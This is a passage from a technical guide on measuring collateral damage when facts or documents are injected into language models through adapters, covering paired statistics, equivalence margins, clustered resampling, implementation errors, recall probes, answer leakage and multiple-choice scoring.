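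The same approach works for the interaction in the nine-point example. For each question, the evaluator takes the change that boosting makes with the target document and subtracts the change it makes with the null document. The mean of these differences is the interaction, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error. Suppose boosting turns 8% of answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right with the target document, and 4% and 1% with the null document. If the two sets of flips are unrelated, the four-point interaction has an interval of about ±2.3 points with 1,000 questions. With 200 questions the interval is about ±5.1 points, which includes zero.

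All of these intervals rest on the normal approximation, which fails on short tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on shorter tests. For 14 right answers out of 15, the normal approximation gives an interval from 81% to 106%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single accuracy, gives 70% to 99%. If no answer flips, the paired formula gives a standard error of zero, even though zero flips in 15 questions is compatible with a true flip rate of up to 22%, by the exact binomial limit. For paired differences on short tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval and supply code for it.

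### "No significant drop" does not mean "no damage"

A p-value of 0.16 is weak evidence of harm, but it isn't evidence that the adapter is safe, because the interval from −2.4 to +0.4 includes a loss of two points as well as zero. A short enough test would almost never find a significant drop, no matter how much damage the adapter did.

To support a claim of no damage, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, which means assuming that the loss is at least as large as some margin and checking whether the data rule that out. Evaluators usually run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and both pass exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the margin. For the 30 losses and 20 gains, the 90% interval is −1.0 ± 1.645 × 0.71, or about −2.2 to +0.2, so the result passes with a margin of 3 points but not with a margin of 2. If the evaluator is worried only about losses, only the lower end of the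 interval matters.

The same data can pass or fail depending on the margin, so the evaluator needs to fix the margin before seeing the data. Choosing a margin of 3 points after seeing a change of −2.2 does not show that the change is negligible. For example, *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), a study of converting image-recognition models to run in 8 bits on small devices, uses a fixed criterion. It treats a converted model as equivalent if the whole interval for its change in accuracy lies within 1 point of zero.

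The acceptable margin depends on how much harm an extra wrong answer does and how often unrelated questions come up, so no statistical rule can set it. If a system handles 10,000 unrelated questions a day, a 2-point margin means accepting up to 200 extra wrong answers daily in exchange for injecting the document. That might be reasonable for a trivia assistant but unacceptable for one that answers questions about drug doses.

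A loss can also be both statistically significant and negligible. Given enough questions, an evaluator might measure a loss of 0.5 points with an interval of ±0.3, which excludes zero but is well inside a 2-point margin. Kübler and colleagues report that their tests can distinguish real losses as small as 0.3 points from noise.

### How many questions a test needs

Before running a test, the evaluator can work out how large a loss it could find. For a loss δ and a flip rate f, an 80% chance of reaching significance at the two-sided 5% level requires roughly

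n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − δ²) / δ²

questions. This is a special case of a formula that Miller gives, with one fixed answer per question. For a 2-point loss it comes to about 970 questions if 5% of answers flip and about 2,900 if 15% do. Boosting is likely to raise the flip rate, so a test that is long enough for the plain adapter may be too short for the boosted one. A small pilot can supply f.

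Showing that damage is below 2 points takes a similar number of questions. If the adapter does no net harm, an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test takes about 770 questions at a 5% flip rate and about 2,300 at 15%, considering only the lower end of the interval. If the true loss is 1 point, it is only 1 point below the limit, and the 5% case needs about 3,100 questions. Adapters with small but real effects therefore need the most questions to pass.

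With 200 questions and a 5% flip rate, the smallest loss an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting is about 4.4 points. Only ten answers flip in such a test, so nearly all ten would have to change from right to wrong to produce a loss that large.

Cheng and colleagues first found that selective boosting raised the score on 50 SQuAD questions by 3 points. On 200 questions, the score was 69.6 with selective boosting and 70.0 without. They now attribute the earlier gain to variance in the subset and warn against treating it as a consistent improvement. Because SQuAD gives partial credit for overlapping words, the standard error should be calculated from the per-question differences in credit, but the share of answers that flip between right and wrong gives a rough idea of the scale. If 5% of 50 answers flipped, the 95% interval would be about ±6 points, and at 15% it would be almost ±11. With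 200 questions, the same flip rates would give intervals of about ±3 to ±5 points. The rerun is good reason to drop the claimed gain, but it doesn't rule out a loss of a few points.

Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, because questions that never flip use compute without giving any information about the change. They cut MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by almost half while keeping most of the questions that do flip. However, removing questions inflates the loss in percentage points. A net loss of ten questions is 1 point on a 1,000-question test and 2 points on a 500-question test. An evaluator who shortens the test this way has to widen the equivalence margin in proportion or convert the result back to the full set.

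### Fifteen documents on the same fifteen questions

Cheng and colleagues asked the same 15 general-knowledge questions after injecting each of 15 conflict documents, which gave 225 answers, about 205 of them correct. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the accuracy would be about 1.9 percentage points.

The answers are not independent, because the same 15 questions are repeated for each document. The base model missed one of them. If the adapted model also missed that question every time, it accounts for 15 of the roughly 20 wrong answers, and the other 14 misses add almost no information to the first. Using more documents shows how damage varies between documents, but not whether the adapter would have damaged answers to other questions.

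Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the cost of this sort of repetition with mathematics problems built from templates by changing the names and numbers. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2. The classical correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

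where m is the number of answers per source and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same source. For these templates ρ was 0.74. If answers to the same question under different documents were that alike, 225 answers would carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

This correction handles one kind of grouping, but the damage test has two, since every answer belongs to a question and to a document. Take the change in each answer compared with the base model, and let σ_Q be how much the average change varies between questions, σ_D how much it varies between documents, and σ_QD what is left over. With Q questions and D documents,

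SE² = σ_Q²/Q + σ_D²/D + σ_QD²/(QD)

In an invented example, σ_Q is 20 points, σ_D is 3 and σ_QD is 15. If 15 documents share the same 15 questions, the standard error is 5.3 points, whereas treating the 225 answers as independent would give 1.7. Doubling the number of documents lowers the standard error only to 5.2, while doubling the number of questions lowers it to 3.8. Giving each document its own 15 questions works much better, lowering it to 1.8 with the same 225 adapted answers and 210 more from the base model.

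With thousands of questions but only three documents, the document term alone is 3/√3, or 1.7 points, and adding more questions will not reduce it.

When every document meets every question, the evaluator can get an interval by resampling both together:

1. Make a grid with a row for each question and a column for each document. Each cell holds the adapted model's mark minus the base model's, which is −1, 0 or +1.
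2. Draw 15 rows at random with replacement, so that some rows appear twice and others not at all. Draw 15 columns in the same way.
3. Average the cells where the drawn rows and columns cross.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

Drawing single cells instead would break up the rows and columns and bring back the false precision. If the questions include KID-Bench-style paraphrases, all phrasings of a question should stay in one row, as in *A Calibrated Instrument*. If each document has its own questions, the evaluator draws whole documents along with their questions. In all these designs, the null documents need the same treatment as the target documents.

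Resampling can't make up for having very few documents or questions. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals made by resampling whole sources contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. On a programming benchmark, they contained it 53% of the time with two software projects and 0% with one. Pulici and colleagues give a similar warning about their own intervals that are based on only five collections of articles. An alternative is to fit a statistical model with random effects. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, includes an effect for each question or group of questions, which reproduces Miller's paired and clustered formulas for two language models and extends them to any number. A damage test would need a second random effect for documents, and three documents would still provide little data for estimating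 it.

The effect of grouping varies widely. Miller found that allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test and raised it by only 10% on another. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking of models unchanged. SQuAD also has several questions per passage, so the evaluator should check how much grouping changes the standard error there.

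### Many comparisons, and flips that cancel

A thorough study of damage might use four test families and three settings (plain, selective and conflict-aware), which makes 12 comparisons. If none of the adapters did any harm and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each p-value would have to be below about 0.004. Holm's method is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on until one is above its threshold. Another option is to name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. Pulici and colleagues did this, and they say that an interval that barely excludes zero in one of the other comparisons is weak evidence.

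To claim that an adapter does no damage on any of four tests, the evaluator needs it to pass the equivalence test on all four. This requires no correction for multiple comparisons, because a harmful adapter would have to pass on every test where it does harm. However, requiring four passes reduces power. If a harmless adapter has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it will pass all four only 41% of the time.

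Existing software can do most of these calculations. Kübler and colleagues provide a script that works with the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used evaluation program. The Python library in *evalci* (2026) reads the harness's per-question results and handles pairing, clustering and corrections for multiple comparisons.

None of this is possible when a study publishes only average accuracy, which also hides changes that cancel out. In the largest comparison by Blagojevich and Sunderland, storing a model in 4 bits lowered its score by six questions out of 31,275, but 436 answers went from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, the image models that kept their accuracy after conversion still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of their decisions.

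Random disturbance can produce as many gains as losses, even though a question has more wrong answers than right ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains this convincingly for multiple-choice tests. A model usually scores its chosen answer well above the other options when it is right and only slightly above them when it is wrong, so a disturbance changes a larger share of the wrong answers. With four options, a changed wrong answer has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming right. The worked example fits this pattern, with 30 flips among 700 right answers (4.3%) and 20 among 300 wrong ones (6.7%). The balance probably holds less well for open questions such as "Who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*?", where a wrong answer can change to countless other wrong answers.

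Flips that cancel out in the total can hide collateral damage, though they aren't damage in themselves. If the Lyon adapter made 20 correct answers about capital cities wrong and 20 wrong answers on other subjects right, the total score wouldn't change, but the model would be worse at questions about capitals. Reporting losses (L) and gains (G) separately for each subject would reveal this. The number of flips between two runs at β = 0 then shows how many of those flips rounding alone might have produced.

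### Errors that no interval reveals

Everything so far assumes the code does what the evaluator thinks it does. Pulici and colleagues found four faults in their own work, each of which had produced a clean result that they were ready to report. Two of the faults concerned merging, which combines the adapters of several documents into one. The researchers measure a merge by its retention, which is the merged adapter's score divided by the score of each document's own adapter.

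| Error | With the error | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A default length limit cut the answers off long training examples | Adapters trained without the article led those trained with it by 0.168, open-book | They trailed by 0.049 |
| A repetition penalty of 1.1 remained in some of the evaluations | Best retention for one merging method: 1.006 | 0.994 |
| The merging code applied its scaling factor twice | Retention lower by 0.176 to 0.348 | – |
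| Adapters trained on a 4-bit model were evaluated on a 16-bit one | Gain in closed-book recall: 0.139 | 0.094 |

The length limit reversed the finding. The wrong result had a 95% interval of 0.120 to 0.215, so it was highly significant by every test in the preceding pages. An interval describes how much a result would vary if the evaluator repeated the same procedure, so it doesn't account for errors that the procedure makes every time.

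The scaling error was harder to spot because its effect looked like a real finding. To merge N adapters, the code should have given each one a weight of 1/N, but it multiplied both A and B by 1/N, which gave each adapter's own update a weight of 1/N². With 32 documents, that is 1/1,024 instead of 1/32. Retention fell smoothly from 0.82 with four documents to 0.62 with 32, and Pulici and colleagues took this decline for the real effect of merging. With correct scaling, retention stayed at about 0.95 or higher throughout.

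The repetition penalty moved a score by only 0.012, but that was enough to make a merged adapter look better than the originals. The precision error was 4.5 points, about half the true gain in recall. In a damage test, an error that large would be more than twice a 2-point margin.

A mistake like the scaling error would make an adapter look harmless in a test for damage. An adapter applied at a small fraction of its proper strength barely changes any answers, so it would easily pass an equivalence test. Checking that the adapter has learned its own document will catch this, provided the evaluator asks the questions about that document in the same run as the unrelated ones, with the same code and the same β.

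## Recall of unrelated facts

The most direct test for collateral damage is a recall probe, a set of short factual questions that the base model answers correctly without any document. The evaluator asks them again with the adapter attached and counts the wrong answers.

### Choosing the facts

One right answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. A model that guesses "United States" whenever it is unsure of a country will often be right, and a slight disturbance may change the guess. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check called SLiCK. They asked each question 20 times, each time after three randomly chosen example questions with answers, and counted a fact as highly known only if the model was right every time.

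Selecting facts this way can create false losses, because the base model gets some of them right by luck. Suppose it would miss 4% of the selected facts when the questions are reworded. An evaluator who assumes a base score of 100% would blame those misses on the adapter. It is safer to select the facts with one set of prompts, test with another, and run the base model on both. Facts that the base model gets right every time are also the hardest for an adapter to make the model forget, so it helps to add a second group that the base model usually gets right.

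The evaluator then grades the questions by their distance from the document, since remote questions alone would miss damage to neighbouring facts. For the document that moves the French capital to Lyon, the grades might look like this:

| Connection to the document | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | What is the official language of France? | French |
| Same relation | What is the capital of Germany? | Berlin |
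| Same answer (the old one) | In which city is the Louvre? | Paris |
| Same answer (the new one) | In which city is Interpol's headquarters? | Lyon |
| None | What is the tallest mountain? | Mount Everest |

If the adapter responds to any question about a capital, the model will get Germany's capital wrong. If the adapter lowers the score of "Paris" everywhere, the model will do worse on the Louvre question. An adapter that raises the score of "Lyon" everywhere would improve the answer about Interpol, so a gain in that row can also be a sign of damage.

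Each grade needs enough questions to be scored separately. If 50 of 1,000 questions are about capitals and the adapter makes the model miss ten that it used to answer correctly, the total score falls by one point, but the score on capitals falls by 20 points.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, automated the grading. They built a graph of 432,562 facts, checked against the database Wikidata, and linked any two facts that share an entity. The distance between two facts is the number of links between them. This method can grade far more facts than anyone could by hand, but it ignores the type of relation each fact describes. The facts about the capitals of France and Germany could be several links apart, even though the questions that test them differ by only one word.

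Wording also matters, because a question phrased like the document is more likely to trigger the adapter. "What is the capital of Germany?" is a harder test than "From which city do Germans run their government?" When Cheng and colleagues rewrote their 69 questions on deep conflicts in five styles, the success rate of conflict-aware boosting ranged from 59.4% to 71.0%. Those questions were about the documents themselves, but there is no obvious reason why wording would not affect unrelated questions too.

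### How scoring can hide or invent a loss

KID-Bench's case-insensitive substring rule is convenient when a model answers in full sentences, but in a recall probe it can mark wrong answers correct and correct answers wrong.

Substring matching hides a loss of recall when a wrong answer contains the right one. For example, "Berlin was the capital until the government moved to Lyon" is marked correct because it contains "Berlin". The problem is worse for short answers. The chemical symbol for gold is Au, so a case-insensitive match accepts any reply containing the word "because".

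String matching can report a false loss when the adapter changes the style of the answer. If the expected string is "Mount Everest" and the adapted model answers "Everest", the rule marks a correct answer wrong. A list of accepted aliases fixes this case, but not all others. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, accepted any of several aliases, yet their examples of lost facts still include a question about where Amir Mokri was born. The model answered "Iran" before training and "Tehran" afterwards. The second answer is more precise and doesn't contradict the first.

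Exact matching is stricter and produces more false losses when an adapter makes a model wordier. Zhang and colleagues used exact matching but accepted aliases. They reduced another source of error by leaving out relations with several right answers, such as a person's children.

A reasonable compromise is to match aliases as whole words and then read every answer whose mark changed. If 5% of 1,000 marks change, that means reading 50 pairs of answers. Small differences in the matching rule can change scores. Cheng and colleagues tested ROME, an older method for editing single facts, on 40 questions and counted 29 successes with substring matching but 28 with whole-word matching. That one-answer difference is 2.5 percentage points, which is more than a 2-point equivalence margin.

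### Locality and specificity

These tests come from knowledge editing, the field that produced ROME, in which researchers change one fact at a time in a model's existing weights. From about 2022, they checked whether an edit had affected anything else by using scores called locality and specificity, which measure how far the answers to other questions stay the same. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, point out that such measures were built around facts of the form subject, relation, object, which makes them awkward to apply to ordinary documents. A score that only checks for change also counts an unchanged wrong answer as a success.

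Recent studies mostly start with facts that the model got right before injection and count how many it gets wrong afterward, sometimes grouping them by their distance from the injected facts. Sun and colleagues instead measured how much more likely an injected word became in unrelated sentences.

### Fifteen easy questions

Cheng and colleagues used a much simpler recall probe for boosted document adapters. Its 15 questions cover facts such as the largest planet, the tallest mountain and the author of *Romeo and Juliet*. Conflict-aware boosting lowered the score from 14 to an average of 13.7 over 15 documents.

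Only the 14 facts that the base model knew can show a loss. If an adapter damaged a random 5% of everything the model knows, all 14 would have a 49% chance of surviving (0.95 to the power of 14). That chance falls to 23% if the adapter damaged 10%, and to 4% if it damaged 20%. For any single adapter, the probe will therefore reliably detect damage only if it affects about a fifth or more of the model's knowledge. The 14 facts are also among the best known in the world rather than a random sample, so the base model probably prefers the right answers by wide margins, and none of the three examples has anything to do with the capital of France or the formula of water.

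The average of 13.7 corresponds to four or five lost answers out of 210. One fragile question that failed under a third of the documents could account for all of them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the override does not damage unrelated knowledge. The result does show that boosting did not severely damage the model's general recall, but the same score would be consistent with a loss of several percent on less famous facts, or a much larger loss on facts close to the document. They also give no score for the plain adapter on these questions, so the small drop can't be attributed to the boost.

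### Questions that need an old fact and a new one

The 50 combination questions in KID-Bench approach the problem from another side. A document might state that an invented company has its headquarters in Portland, Oregon, and the question might require the capital of that state. The model needs the new fact from the adapter and the old one (Salem) from its own weights, so damage to either should lower the score. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 50:

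| Model | Plain adapter | Selective boosting | Conflict-aware boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 34 | 34 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 39 | 36 | 37 |
| Qwen-4B | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| Total (of 150) | 112 | 110 | 110 |

With conflict-aware boosting, Gemma answered two fewer questions correctly and Qwen two more, although Qwen's boost was larger (β = 3.0). The 50 questions cover only 25 documents, so a drop of two could come from one fact asked about in two ways. These results show no sign that boosting damages old knowledge, but a loss of several points could easily go unnoticed.

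The test also works only if the question needs both facts, and the item about Finland's currency does not. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter design with SHINE adapters. They paired an invented fact in the adapter with a real fact that Qwen3-8B could recall, and asked 800 questions for each order of the two facts. When the real fact came first, the model named the intermediate entity in 95.00% of cases and reached the final answer in 3.12%. When the invented fact came first, the figures were 97.00% and 0.25%. With the invented fact in the prompt instead of the adapter, the model reached the final answer in 80% to 83% of cases.

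In 95% of the cases behind the 3.12%, the model recalled the old fact with the adapter attached but failed at the last step, combining it with the other fact, so the figure should not be read as collateral damage. Evaluators who use two-step questions should therefore also test each step separately. Otherwise they can't distinguish a failure to combine two intact facts from the loss of one.

### From one new fact to 3,000

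Pletenev and colleagues ran a far larger test of recall, with adapters trained directly on facts. They generated 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each one with ten different prompts. The model was never right on 14,373 questions, sometimes right on 3,931 and always right on 2,732.

They then picked between 1 and 3,000 of the unknown facts and trained a rank-1 adapter on them for ten passes, with a learning rate of 0.001. In some runs they added one or ten paraphrases of each new fact, or one or ten facts that the model already knew. Afterwards they asked all 21,036 questions again. Even with 3,000 new facts and no added data, the model answered 98% of the questions about those facts correctly.

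The table shows results for runs without added data. The first two columns count facts that moved all the way between "always right" and "never right". Pletenev and colleagues do not give those counts for the two largest runs. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a popular misconception, and the score here measures how often the model picks the one true option.

| New facts | Always → never right | Never → always right | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
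|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.677 | 0.382 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.682 | 0.359 |
| 10 | 409 | 111 | 0.615 | 0.305 |
| 50 | 392 | 241 | 0.660 | 0.306 |
| 100 | 314 | 185 | 0.663 | 0.304 |
| 500 | – | – | 0.649 | 0.290 |
| 3,000 | – | – | 0.579 | 0.294 |

Injecting one new fact did almost no harm to the facts the model had always got right. Injecting ten made the model lose 409 of these 2,732 facts, or 15%. It gained fewer facts than it lost, even though it had over five times as many to gain.

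Pletenev and colleagues also report the share of facts that moved by at least one category. After the adapter was taught one new fact, 0.053 moved down and 0.034 moved up. After ten, the shares were 0.245 and 0.021. The figures for one fact are probably quite noisy, because a single changed answer can move a question that the model got right once in ten tries into the "never" group. Running the original model on a second set of ten prompts would have shown how much movement to expect from wording alone. After 3,000 new facts, the upward share (0.222) was close to the downward share (0.235), but the test includes the questions used in training, so many of the upward moves are facts that the adapter was taught.

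Adding known facts to the training data gave mixed results. In the run with 3,000 new facts, adding ten known facts for each new one cut the downward share from 0.235 to 0.149. But the adapter then learned only 48% of the new facts, and MMLU fell further, from 0.579 to 0.554. The drop in the downward share is also hard to interpret, because Pletenev and colleagues drew some of the known facts from the same pool they used for testing. The model may have retained some of these facts because it had just been trained on them.

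### Why ten facts did more harm than a hundred

The MMLU score drops by 6.2 points after the adapter learns ten facts, recovers most of that after 50 or 100, and then declines again. The standard error of each score is 0.4 points, so the choice of questions can't explain the dip. Mistral-7B's score also dropped sharply between one fact and ten and recovered slightly at 100, which makes a single unlucky run a less likely explanation.

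The model's answers were less varied after training on ten facts. Across roughly 210,000 replies (ten for each question), the original model gave 48,136 different answers, and its most common one, "Animalia", appeared 661 times. After training on ten facts, the number of different answers fell to 22,804, and the model named the French town of Alençon in 9,393 replies, about one in 22. With 100 facts, the number of different answers was back up to 49,403.

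The spread of taught answers to other questions explains only part of this collapse. In the run with ten facts, the model gave one of the over-repeated answers for 29% of the 409 lost facts, but an answer from the training set for only 4%. So for at least a quarter of the lost facts, it gave an over-repeated answer that was not among the ten it had been taught.

Pletenev and colleagues connect the collapse with small training sets made up largely of new facts. The learning rate of 0.001 probably contributes too. It is four times the rate that Zhang and colleagues used for their adapters, and with ten facts and a batch size of 16, ten passes amount to only about ten large updates. A rank-1 adapter is also limited in how differently it can treat questions, because each adapted matrix can only add some multiple of one fixed vector to its output. But the run with one fact had the same rank, the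 same learning rate and about as many updates, and did not collapse, so neither the learning rate nor the rank fully explains the collapse. The results apply most directly to aggressive training of very small adapters, and other studies find LoRA nearly harmless under different conditions.

More training on the same facts did not remove the damage to MMLU. The lowest MMLU score, 0.441, came from training on 3,000 facts with ten paraphrases each. Paraphrases did reduce the drop on TruthfulQA, where the run with ten facts scored 0.343 with one paraphrase per fact and 0.305 without paraphrases. Boosted document adapters on Gemma-2B also do worst on TruthfulQA. Results on other tests varied. Between one fact and ten, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of easy school science questions, fell from 0.797 to 0.725, while accuracy on LogiQA, a logic test, barely changed.

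### Models that stop declining to answer

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 3,189 of the 21,036 questions, about 15%, with phrases such as "I couldn't find any information". After training on one new fact, it declined 758, and after training on ten, it declined none. It declined at most five in every run with ten or more new facts for which Pletenev and colleagues give a count.

This change barely affects accuracy, because a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero, and it can even look like an improvement. Of the 111 questions that went from never right to always right after training on ten new facts, the original model had declined about 23. Most of the other 3,000 or so declined questions presumably now get a confident wrong answer, such as an invented birthplace, which is worse for users than an admission of ignorance.

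A likely cause is that every training example had an answer, so none showed the model declining to give one. A hypernetwork trained only on questions about its document might have the same effect, though Pletenev and colleagues did not test one. A probe that contains only facts the base model knows will miss this problem. The evaluator should add questions that the base model declines, such as ones about invented people, and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

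### Injected answers that turn up elsewhere

With larger training sets, the model sometimes answered unrelated questions with answers it had been taught. In the runs with 500 new facts, this happened for 22% to 23% of the firmly known facts that the model lost. Some of these matches are coincidence, since 500 answers will include common ones such as London.

Sun and colleagues studied this leakage by training a model on one text at a time. They had a language model write 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. One text claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

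Their score for this effect, which they call priming, is the average over unrelated sentence openings of

probability of the keyword after training ÷ probability before training

If the probability of "vermilion" after the words "The color of the sand typically is" rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, but the model will still nearly always name another colour. The score therefore detects leakage long before any answers change, so a high value does not by itself mean that accuracy has fallen.

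The leak was strongest within a theme. A text about a colour, for example, affected other sentences about colours much more than sentences about countries or jobs. The probability of a text's keyword before training predicted the leak. Texts caused priming when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when the keyword was more expected. This held for three families of models, and three exposures to a text were enough to cause priming. Documents that contradict facts a model has learned also contain very unlikely words, such as "Lyon" after "The capital of France is". They may therefore leak more than documents about invented companies, although Sun and colleagues trained the models directly and did not use hypernetworks.

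They also found that discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut the median priming score in PaLM-2 by 96%, while the model still retained the text. Selective boosting does nearly the reverse by amplifying the layers where the adapter is largest. The comparison is only suggestive, because discarding acts on single weights and boosting acts on whole layers, but it is a reason to check for leakage after boosting.

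For hypernetworks, the closest evidence comes from a second experiment by Zheng and colleagues. They put two invented facts with the same relation but different subjects into one SHINE adapter, then asked two-step questions that began with one of the subjects. On questions about the first subject, the model named that subject's entity in 48% of cases and the other subject's entity in 46%. On questions about the second, the figures were 49% and 45%. The adapter seems to respond to the relation and largely ignore the subject. If so, an adapter holding the Lyon document would also push the model towards "Lyon" on a question about Germany, and the answer would stay correct only if the model already associated Germany with Berlin strongly enough. However, the subjects were made-up names, which may be harder to tell apart than France and Germany.

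### Which facts are most at risk

Kaplan and colleagues offer an explanation of why leakage follows similarity. They treat the model's memory as a table that links a vector for each subject (its key, k) to a vector for each answer (u). Learning that a new subject j has answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

η⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The first factor is the push towards the new answer. The second determines how much of that push reaches the old subject.

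In their main example, the model learns that an invented town called Bergadena is in Greece. Suppose this raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena by 4, and that the model originally scored "Italy" 2 higher than "Greece" for Milan. If the keys of Bergadena and Milan have a cosine of 0.71, the score of "Greece" for Milan rises by 2.84, which is enough to change the answer to "Greece" if the score of "Italy" stays the same. With a cosine of 0.45, it rises by only 1.8 and the model still answers "Italy".

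Those cosines come from the experiment, though the scores are invented. Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-1.5B 10,000 false locations, using names that resembled real cities to varying degrees:

| Type of name | Mean cosine with real cities | Loss on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
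| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Injecting a million facts lowered recall by 39 points when the facts used city-like names and by at most 4 when they used random identifiers. This is strong evidence that similarity matters more than the number of facts, at least for this one relation.

In a more ordinary setting, with training on 8,000 new facts and 8,000 known ones about real entities, accuracy on other known facts fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. It stayed at about 96% when training used only known facts, so the new facts caused the loss. LoRA did not prevent the loss at any rank tested, but adding a penalty for changes in the model's output probabilities limited it to about 2 points. One document contains far fewer facts than these training sets, and the formula does not directly estimate the damage from training on a single document.

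Zhang and colleagues tested small updates, such as moving the French capital to Lyon, and found losses that are hard to explain as damage spreading only to closely related facts. For each update, they trained an adapter on 150 questions about the new fact and 500 others meant to keep the rest of the model stable. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B lost 94% of the facts it had previously answered correctly one link away from the updated fact, and 75% of those five links away. The average loss was 36% across four models and about 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and another fact.

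Facts that share their answer with many others in the graph were lost more often than facts with rare answers. This is surprising, because well-known facts should be more firmly stored in a model, and according to Kaplan and colleagues, firmly stored facts are harder to overturn. The way the facts were selected may explain this. Zhang and colleagues kept every fact that the model got right once, in one wording, and lucky guesses are more likely when the answer is a common one, such as "United States". Pairs with nearly identical names had a loss rate of 64% but made up less than 1% of the total, so similar names explain little of the overall loss.

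A 75% loss five links away looks more like general damage, or a change in answer style that exact matching penalizes, than the influence of one false capital. Zhang and colleagues describe a check on 50 unrelated questions that could help settle this, but they report no scores for it. They also did not compare these adapters with ones trained in the same way on a remote fact. Without that comparison, only the 19-point difference between one link and five can be tied to distance from the update.

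## Multiple-choice reasoning and mathematics

A model that retains every fact it knew can still do worse on multiple-choice questions and word problems, which also require it to compare options or carry out several steps in order. Scores also depend on whether the scoring program can read the model's answer, and an adapter can change the answer's format without reducing the model's ability.

### Reading the answer from four probabilities

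A typical multiple-choice prompt contains a question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The model then gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. The program ignores all of them except the four letters and takes the most probable letter as the answer:

answer = the letter o in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(o | prompt)

Choosing the answer letter with the highest next-token probability takes one pass through the model and leaves no text to interpret. But it always returns a letter, even if the model would have generated something else. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this misleads. The most probable token may not be a letter, or it may be a letter with another meaning, such as the article "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

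In this invented example, the base model is about to write "B" and the adapted model is about to write "The answer is B":

| Next token | Base model | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| The | 0.02 | 0.950 |
| All others | 0.02 | 0.041 |

The program marks the adapted model wrong because A is slightly more probable than B, though both probabilities are tiny. The problem is visible in the sum of the four letters' probabilities, which is 0.96 for the base model and 0.009 with the adapter. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this sum the option mass and treats a median below 0.5 as a warning.

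Guo and colleagues show how much a score can differ from what the model writes. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many readers out of 100 would answer it correctly, with five permitted numbers. Qwen3-4B started by answering the quoted question instead, so the total probability it gave to the five numbers (the option mass) had a median of less than one in a hundred trillion. The program still returned a forecast every time. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at distinguishing questions that a reader got right from the rest (0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the figure rose to 0.62.

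A score can still be informative when the option mass is low. In another of their experiments, comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" predicted quite well (0.86) whether a model's trivia answers were correct, even though the two words together had almost no probability. If the option mass falls when the adapter is attached, the evaluator should therefore check further before concluding anything, for example by starting both models' replies with "The answer is" and seeing whether the gap between them closes.

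The other common method is to let the model write a reply and extract a letter from it, which makes the score depend heavily on the extraction rule. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) counts a reply as correct if it, or its last non-empty line, begins with the right letter, so "The answer is B" fails even when B is correct. An adapter that teaches a model to answer in full sentences would therefore lower its score under this rule, even if the model still chose the right answers.

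Using both methods on the same questions helps separate the effect of answer format from the model's ability. The methods can also disagree for reasons other than format, because the first token's probabilities describe the model's immediate choice, which may differ from the answer it would reach after writing out its reasoning. An adapter that damages long chains of reasoning could leave that immediate choice unchanged.

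### Guessing and the order of the options

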